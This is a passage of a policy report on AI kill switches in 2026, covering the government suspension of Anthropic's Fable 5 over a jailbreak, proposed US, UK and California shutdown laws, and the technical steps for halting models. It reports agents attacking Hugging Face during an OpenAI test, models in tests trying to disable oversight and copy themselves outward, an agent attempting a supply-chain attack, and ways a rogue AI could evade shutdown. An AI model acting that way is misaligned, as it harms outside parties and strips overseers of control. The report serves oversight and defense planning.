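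Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the directive and described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the method find only a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Anthropic added that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would end new releases across the industry. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by law.

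Anthropic later ran the test from Amazon's report on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the report's only working exploit. Anthropic is defending itself here, but its claims are specific, and anyone with the report could check them. The jailbreak looks minor from the public evidence, but that doesn't make it unreasonable to have asked for a pause of a few days for an independent check.

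Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any link to the dispute. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling did not cover the export order, and nobody has shown that hostility toward Anthropic motivated the order. But Lutnick gave no reasons for it, so that motive is hard to rule out.

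### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Until then, the order had barred those employees from using the model while Anthropic was trying to repair its safeguards, much as Rozenshtein had feared. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online on July 1.

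*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms of Lutnick's final letter, based on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company fails to meet the terms or circumstances change. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce and notes that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had good reason to avoid open hostility.

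Anthropic also started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The scale could become the trigger that was missing in June, although the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

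The Anthropic letter also gave the government leverage over developers that had not received one. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Vetting before release was officially voluntary under an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days before the letter, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip it.

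### Where the time went

| Step | Time taken in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detection | About two days from release to Amazon's warning |
| Finding the source | None, because everyone knew whose model it was |
| Decision | About a day, from Jassy's call to Lutnick's letter |
| Legal authorization | No separate delay |
| Execution | Under five hours, from the letter to the shutdown |
| Recovery | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls |

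Using existing law let Commerce act sooner than if it had waited for Congress to pass a new one. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, passed the House in January 2026 but was still pending at the end of June. Had Commerce waited for it, the models would have stayed online throughout. By acting sooner, Commerce accepted the risk that a court would later find it had no such authority.

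The law provided no independent technical review before the order and no published criteria for imposing or lifting it. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license, but Anthropic got its models back by negotiation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the damage on these gaps. He proposes that Congress create a review agency and a separate emergency power with several levels of severity. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to attackers, the agency could limit who uses it and require more detailed logs. Temporary restrictions would be reserved for dangerous abilities behind safeguards that people can bypass, and emergency orders for acute threats to national security. Anthropic eventually made a repair, and if its account of the jailbreak is right, the June case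 belonged at the lowest level.

Rasser proposes a 72-hour review for urgent claims, then a temporary order, then a written decision within 30 days. He answers the objection that nobody can assess a frontier model in three days by saying that reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against tests they had already run before release. This is believable because the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff. The timing is a bigger problem in a loss-of-control emergency. The June order took about a day from warning to letter, and a mandatory three-day review would have delayed it. It would probably be better to let an official immediately order a short pause that lapses unless the review supports it.

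The breadth of the cutoff itself caused harm. A British member of Parliament said hospitals in the UK had been using Fable 5, though the model had been out for only three days. French politicians took the episode as a reason to stop depending on technology that another country can switch off. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that allies should normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, that Washington should choose the narrowest restriction that works, and that essential services such as health care should keep running even in an emergency.

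### Why this was a weak test of a loss of control

Officials were worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and cutting off the users removed most of that danger, even if the model kept running. But a misaligned model can do harm without any customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed a month later. The order did not require Anthropic to stop running the model or delete any copy of it.

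The order also depended on the company's willingness to obey. Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it complied within hours of receiving the letter. Another developer might have gone to court that evening, or kept serving its American customers and argued about the rest.

The model did nothing to prevent its own shutdown. Officials argued with Anthropic for most of Friday, set a deadline, let it pass and waited almost five more hours after the letter, but the delay did not make the jailbreak harder to deal with. A system that was copying itself to other computers could have used that time to make more copies.

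## What new AI emergency powers have been proposed, and how would they work?

The June order showed that an existing export rule can be used to take an AI model offline, but that it is poorly suited to the purpose. Lawmakers in Washington, London and Sacramento have since proposed powers written specifically for AI. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both the June shutdown and the attack on Hugging Face.

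Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raises the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that attack. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its models were involved. The early date may also explain why the bill is so poorly suited to the attack.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

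These thresholds exempt small firms, but they also exempt a developer that has spent billions on training and sold little so far. A company that only publishes its model's weights for download might not be covered either, because a download may not count as a hosted service. Even if it were covered, it could not switch off other people's copies.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover an unreleased model. To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to third parties and earn its $500 million from "such technology", which could mean one system or large AI systems in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the narrow view that only systems offered to third parties count. Under that reading, the bill would also miss almost every new model, since a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025.

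That result is so odd that a judge might prefer the broader reading, under which a company that sells one large model must be able to shut down all its large models, released or not. The definition of the technology itself doesn't mention release. The broader reading seems more plausible, but a company facing an emergency order would have a strong incentive to argue for the narrow one.

The secretary of homeland security could reduce the doubt when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems. The secretary must update them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's computer security arm. Regular updates make sense in any case, because $100 million buys more computing power each year.

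### How a shutdown order would work

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers.

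Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
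- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing.

The bill requires that an incident "has occurred" before the secretary can act, but only one of the four kinds of incident requires anyone to have suffered harm. If a model on the market hid an ability from its monitors, the secretary could act before it hurt anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes an order that follows a serious incident, which fits the bill's wording, while the group's president, Brad Carson, describes the government acting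 on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm".

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that a programming assistant that changed one minor safety setting without permission would arguably qualify. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but little else in the bill would stop a secretary from closing a nationwide service over such a change.

Under the bill, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It must do all this "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline in hours. Officials then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Because the weights are preserved, a shutdown would stop the model without destroying it. This helps investigators, but the model could still be restarted or stolen.

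The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. But the order has no expiry date, and the bill contains no test for lifting it. A company that lost its petition would be bargaining with officials over unpublished conditions, much as Anthropic was in June.

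Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would quickly ruin a company at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay it for quite a while. The secretary can fine a company only after notice and a chance for a hearing, which is too slow to help in the first hours, though the attorney general could ask a federal court to intervene sooner.

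The bill also forgives any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This clause is presumably meant to protect honest mistakes, but its literal wording would also excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it within 30 days. The bill doesn't require companies to test the mechanism beforehand, although the secretary might be able to add that requirement by rule.

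### Would it have helped in June or July 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model. The bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that no covered incident took place. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had lost control of the environment once its agents were inside another company's servers. This is a decent argument, but the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

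Excluding tests makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and companies would have a reason to test less if each time they succeeded counted as an incident. But the exclusion also discards some of the best early evidence, such as models in controlled tests trying to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, endorsed the bill partly because of that behavior, even though it would not justify an order under the bill.

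Congress could fix this by excluding only behavior whose effects stay inside the test. The secretary probably couldn't make that change alone, because the annual updates cover the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents.

The reporting rule would have done little in July. A company has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of a covered incident. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were the likely cause, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after it told the public. If the 15 days had started with the first alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, one day into the attack. But OpenAI's responders had not understood that alert, so the company was arguably not yet "aware" of an incident. The secretary could act without a report, but would have needed to learn from someone else which company to address.

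Lieu and Moran's other example, the June jailbreak, fits even less well. Fable 5 had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused known damage. The closest clause covers a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context", which a jailbroken model arguably does. But the system must also be pursuing an unintended goal, and a model that looks for software flaws because a user asked is doing what the user wanted. Officials worried about misuse would probably have turned to export law again.

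The bill works best when a large company's released product starts evading its monitors and the company hesitates to withdraw it. That could well happen, and the secretary would then have a clear legal basis to act the same day.

Another House bill, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the National Security Agency examine each of the most powerful models for 30 days before release, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Such a review might have found the weakness in Fable 5's filters before the public got the model. But it would not stop a developer from running a model internally before release, as OpenAI was doing in July. The German broadcaster DW made the same point about an existing voluntary commitment on pre-release checks.

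### The rival proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he would let the companies decide whether to use it. That avoids the danger of political abuse. But OpenAI already had a switch in July, so requiring one would have changed nothing then.

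California's plan comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by state agencies dated November 16, 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has proposed a different approach in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Speed | Duration | Review | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | Takes effect despite a petition; no deadline in hours | No limit | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then appeals court | None required |
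| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Company's own judgment | Company | Up to the company | Up to the company | No government order to review | None described |
| Sobel amendment (UK) | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of state | After as much notice as possible | Until the data center has reduced the risk and added monitoring | High Court | Regular emergency exercises |
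| California report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | Immediate | Until the imminent danger has passed | Courts, which could suspend the order | Developers must demonstrate that they can shut models down |

### Britain's data centers

Sobel's amendment would regulate data centers as well as the AI systems they run. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order and practice using it. An order could cover an unreleased model, or a copy stolen by criminals, if it was running in Britain. Ministers could also act before an incident occurred. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and backs the amendment, wants them to be able to act if they believe someone is developing superintelligent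 AI in Britain.

The notice requirement is a weakness. Ministers would have to warn operators as early as possible so that operators could go to the High Court, but in a fast emergency ministers might have to act without any warning. Compared with the Civil Contingencies Act, the amendment would mainly add an earlier trigger, equipment already in place, and staff who have practiced with it.

In September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a last resort. The government rejected the proposal within days. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain achieves little if the model stays available elsewhere, according to BBC reporting relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

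This is true of a model that runs in Virginia and has customers in Leeds, but it is a weaker answer when the dangerous copy is in a British data center, the case Sobel's amendment deals with best. Britain also depends heavily on foreign suppliers, and critics in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) want British firms to reduce that dependence as well.

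The wider bill may still change. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* counts 64 government amendments and another 48 from one peer, Lord Holmes. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI.

### California's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch for AI. On September 18, 2026, after the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents, he asked state agencies how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies met their November 16 deadline.

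Under the California proposal, state officials could halt a model immediately, and the order would stand unless a court suspended it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, says officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance. These rules would address two gaps in the House bill, which sets no test for ending an order and allows action only after an incident.

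CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a fallback for when a company refuses to contain its own system. That should keep officials out of most incidents, but it could add a round of negotiation like the one on June 12, unless the law sets a short deadline for the company to act.

The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. For the July attack, OpenAI would have had to report by July 22 if the 48 hours had started when it identified its agents, or by June 29, 12 days before the attack, if they had started with the first alert. To meet the earlier deadline, OpenAI would have had to recognize the alert as reportable.

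Independent testers would follow a model through training, development and deployment, so the state might learn of problems before release. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also mentions a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would be more useful than a shutdown order against a fast takeoff, because it could slow the process before anyone had to identify a rogue system.

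### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The proposals differ most on who decides. Companies know their systems best but lose money when they stop them. Ministers can overrule a company but may want to punish it, as some observers suspected in June. The House bill's safeguard is weak because the secretary only has to consult two colleagues who work for the same president. Australia's law at least requires three ministers to agree before the government steps in.

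Klaassen and Frazier's question about what an order would shut off is also hard to answer. An order against a "system" could cover one model, every version of it, or every product built on it. In July, an order that named a single model would have missed the last version that OpenAI found. An order that covered everything would affect hospitals and banks that had built the model into their software. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt most such products from that duty, but the products would still stop working if the model behind them went offline.

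Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The July attack supports his first point, but the June order took effect within hours, so officials can act quickly once they know the source. His second worry applies most to the House bill, which lets a company claim an untested capability. California's demonstrations and Sobel's drills would make such claims harder.

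A company could also argue that the US Constitution entitles it to a hearing before officials shut down its main product. American courts allow the hearing to come afterwards when delay would be dangerous. In 1908, the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy spoiled food before any hearing. That reasoning would probably protect a short emergency order, but it gets weaker the longer the order lasts, which is another reason to give the House bill an expiry date.

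California faces a further problem because its order would affect customers in every state. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers were outside California. But that rule governed sales inside California, whereas a shutdown would take a product away from people in Ohio, where it is legal.

Congress could also override the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier models, would in its original form stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not list shutdown orders, so California might keep its emergency power but lose the information that would help officials decide when to use it. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, circulated an outline on November 19 that would preserve stricter state laws, but no revised bill had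 followed a week later.

### The politics at the end of 2026

President Trump is an obstacle to any federal law. He wants faster AI development to compete with China and has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", Jefferson Public Radio reports. Yet his administration shut down two models in June, so he may object less to shutdowns than to fixed rules about them. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

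Kennedy tried to pass his bill on September 16 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Paul blocked it and offered a study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The Senate never voted on the bill. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect his bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

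Lieu's bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control and where he will hold the party's fourth-highest post. He and Moran cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

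California's recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could introduce bills starting December 7. Newsom is about to leave office, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably have to sign any shutdown law.

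## What has to be built before a shutdown order can take effect?

A company that receives a shutdown order has to stop many separate machines. An AI model is a set of files that contain its weights. To serve customers, engineers load copies of those files onto servers in several data centers, and software divides incoming requests among them. If one copy crashes, the software usually starts another. Agents also need a program that lets them use tools, which often runs on a different computer from the model and sends the model a request before each step.

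Someone could break this chain in several places, which different companies control. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls these places intervention levels. Each level has an owner who is technically able to act there and may not be the developer. The owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many.

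The table below is ordered roughly from the narrowest level to the broadest. The speeds are estimates that assume staff are on duty and the equipment works.

| Level | Owner | Action | Likely speed | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Developer, or a company that resells the model | Suspend the account and cancel its access keys | Seconds to minutes | One customer and that customer's own users |
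| Model service | Developer and every cloud company that hosts the model | Refuse requests and unload the model from the servers | Minutes to an hour | Every product built on the model |
| Network | Cloud company, data center operator or internet provider | Block one address or disconnect a group of machines | Minutes for one address, hours for many networks | Anything from one machine to unrelated services on the same connection |
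| Chip | Cloud company or data center operator | End the job on a chip or switch the chip off | Minutes | Other work on the same chips |
| Data center | Data center operator | Shut down the whole building in an orderly way | Up to several hours | Every customer in the building |
| Power supply | Utility, plus the operator for backup power | Cut the electricity | Minutes for the grid connection, possibly days if the generators keep running | The building, and neighbors on the same line |

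Cutting the power is a crude way to stop an AI system, and it can be slow. Large data centers have batteries and generators to survive a power cut, so a utility can't stop the machines quickly without the operator's help. A sudden loss of power also erases the servers' working memory, which investigators may need to understand what the model was doing. Narrower levels of shutdown are less disruptive, but most of them depend on software that an intruder, or the model itself, might have tampered with. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that software controls may be easier to subvert than the alternatives.

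The right level also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues write that blocking an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once, which the owners would have to coordinate.

Most of the work in a local cutoff is preparation. Before a local cutoff, someone has to find out which cable to unplug, get permission to unplug it, and arrange for any hospital that depends on the system to manage without it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, calls the cutoff itself "probably technically trivial" in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), because "you literally unplug a cable".

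### Finding every copy

A developer needs an inventory of everywhere a model runs or is stored, including cloud companies' servers, backups, versions that customers have adapted, and copies that researchers use for tests. Internal copies are easy to miss. In July, one more version turned up after OpenAI had shut down the rest of a model family.

Governments need a different inventory, one that lists the data centers and chips on which a dangerous model could run. Barnett and colleagues grade how ready the technology for compiling one is. Tracking new chips through manufacturers and distributors gets their top grade, as does inspecting data centers, meaning that no technical hurdle remains. Chips that can verify their own location get the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists. They want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Presumably, someone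 would later have to trace every chip sold in the meantime.

With both inventories, inspectors could spot a building full of busy chips that no developer has accounted for. But an outside victim couldn't use either inventory to identify whose agent was attacking, a problem Hugging Face faced. In interim advice on August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said that organizations whose agents contact other people's systems should make it easy to see where the activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This would help most with accidents, since an agent that was hiding could remove the identifying information.

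### People who can act, and orders they can trust

The NCSC also wants a named person to be responsible for each agent's operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to monitor riskier agents in real time and be able to halt them immediately, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and the model. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

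That person needs written permission, because stopping a major model loses the company money and customers. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even when one is trivial to build. A legal duty would change the incentive somewhat, but a night-shift engineer would probably still hesitate without clear backing from management. The government needs the direct phone number of whoever is on duty at each company that owns an intervention level.

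Those people must then be able to verify that an order is genuine, or a hoaxer could shut down a hospital's supplier with a phone call. Digital signatures solve most of this. The government office signs the order with a secret key, and each company checks the signature with the matching public key, which it received in advance. The order should list the model versions and measures it covers, and carry a date and serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one.

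Companies also need intermediate steps, because an official whose only options are doing nothing and shutting everything down may wait too long. They could first suspend suspicious accounts, then take away the agents' tools and internet access, then refuse new requests, and finally stop every copy. Each step should have a time limit, and staff should move to the next step if the incident continues past it.

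Several of these steps work only if engineers have designed the system for them. The NCSC recommends giving every agent its own identity, so that staff can suspend one without disturbing the rest, and credentials that expire quickly, so that access lapses even if no one cancels it. It also recommends separating the agent's program from the service that runs the model. Staff can then cut the link between them without disconnecting other customers.

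Cutting that link prevents the agent from choosing new actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that a government-backed assessment in July found 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents took unprompted actions involving real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply chain attack on an open-source project, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, the harmful code could have kept running on other people's computers after every copy of the model had stopped.

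### Keeping hospitals running

A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records loses access to it when a shutdown order takes effect. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest replacement, but it may have the same fault, and the order may cover it too. A model from another developer avoids both problems, but the hospital needs to have already tested it with its own records and software.

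The remaining developers may also lack the computing power to take on the extra work. Suppose three developers have equal capacity and each normally uses 70 percent of it. If one has to stop, the other two each have 30 percent to spare, which covers only 60 of the 70 percent needed. About one in seven of the displaced requests would go unanswered, and hospitals would compete for the spare capacity with people who want help with homework unless contracts signed beforehand gave hospitals priority. Services that can't tolerate even a short gap also need a way to work without AI, such as the paper procedures hospitals already use when their computers fail.

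### Proving that the model has stopped

Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the questions that officials should settle when they issue an order. The simplest check is to send the model requests from outside and see whether it answers. This check would have missed the agents in the July attack because they were running in an internal test.

Inspectors would have to compare the cloud companies' job records with the inventory. They could also check whether network traffic, chip activity and power use have fallen, although in a shared data center other customers' work may hide the drop. Barnett and colleagues consider monitoring of data centers by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras technically ready, but they give the lowest grade to monitoring by software alone.

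These checks can show that every copy in the inventory has stopped, but not that the inventory was complete. Engineers also have to disable automatic restarts and lock the stored weights, or a new copy may start up minutes after the inspectors leave.

### A stop order for three cloud companies

Suppose a government orders three cloud companies to shut down a model that they all host. Clouds A and B have prepared for this, but Cloud C has not. All three receive the order at the same time and work in parallel. The figures are invented.

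| Step | Clouds A and B, minutes each | Cloud C, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who can act | 5 | 90 |
| Check that the order is genuine | 5 | 45 |
| Find every copy | 5 | 120 |
| Move hospitals to a fallback | 10 | 60 |
| Refuse new requests | 5 | 5 |
| Stop running copies and lock the stored weights | 10 | 30 |
| Confirm that the model has stopped | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 410 |

The model stops on Clouds A and B after 40 minutes, and inspectors confirm it within the hour. On Cloud C it keeps running for five hours and 50 minutes. If the model can copy itself, the machines on Cloud C may matter as much as all the others, so the response time for the whole order depends on the slowest company.

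Technical work accounts for little of Cloud C's delay. Refusing requests and stopping the copies takes 35 minutes, while finding the copies takes two hours. An inventory as good as the other companies' would save Cloud C 115 minutes, more than any other single improvement.

Officials would also have to decide whether the companies should move the hospitals to a fallback before refusing new requests. If the companies refused requests first, Clouds A and B would cut off outside users ten minutes sooner, but the hospitals would have no service for those ten minutes. A fallback that takes over automatically removes most of this conflict.

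An hour is ambitious. Anthropic took more than four hours to comply in June, though that probably included time to decide how to do so. OpenAI's first stops in July took even longer.

### Copies that nobody can recall

No developer can list all the copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. Hugging Face did not need permission to run GLM-5.2 during its July investigation, and for the same reason the model's developer could not have switched that copy off. Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know that the stolen copy exists.

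Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a rogue model is fairly straightforward while it is confined to data centers. If it has spread across personal computers, they consider it unclear whether a shutdown is technically possible, and finding the copies might be "effectively impossible". The ability to shut a model down is therefore most useful early in an incident, before the model has spread.

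Governments and companies can try to keep a model in that early stage for longer. Barnett and colleagues write that restricting the release of the most dangerous models needs no new technology, and that better protection of weights against theft is feasible but would take significant effort. Models that run only on particular hardware would be useless to most thieves, but this idea also lacks a working prototype. Cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for an escaped system to rent computers or earn money. None of these measures shuts a model down, but an AI system spread across a few thousand home computers has far less computing power than one with a data center.

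### Last resorts

If a rogue AI spread around the world, officials might consider measures that disrupt everyone's computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed an AI so dangerous that great collateral damage would be acceptable.

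The first was a global internet shutdown. The internet has few, if any, central points of control, and traffic can move between more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private lines. Vermeer judged that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. A partial shutdown could slow the AI system's spread, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and military operations. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet.

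He also considered nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground. In his illustration, about 150 explosions would be needed to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, but the power grids people need might be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the explosions would look exactly like a first strike.

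The third option was to release AI tools that hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer found this more promising but highly speculative. A tool able to defeat a rogue AI might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous, and people could lose control of it too.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools probably would not work against an AI system that had already spread worldwide, which makes it more important to prevent that spread. He also found that planning with other countries in advance could create better options, because many governments could then take quick local action together. His analysis is preliminary. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centers, so his pessimistic conclusion does not apply to the preparations described above. He told Hall that local measures could be enough for the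 incidents seen so far.

Governments would have to rebuild much of the internet's physical infrastructure before they could disconnect it quickly, according to Vermeer. They could in principle do this in advance, but the resulting switch would be extraordinarily dangerous.

### The switch as a target

Even a modest shutdown mechanism gives attackers a new target. They could forge an order to take down a service that millions of people use, or disable the mechanism before launching their own attack. Attackers have already targeted industrial safety systems, which Feldgoise and colleagues cite as an established kind of kill switch. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, causing the plant to shut down. Vermeer raises the same concern about the AI tools he studied. A built-in off switch would be useful after a crisis, but a rogue AI might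 find and use it first.

One reply is that much of the risk already exists. Cloud companies can stop any machine they own, and hackers already try to steal the accounts of the staff who do this. Sending a signed order to the same staff adds little danger, because a forger would have to deceive a person as well as steal a key. The need to deceive a person is a good reason not to give officials direct control of the servers, and the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would not do so.

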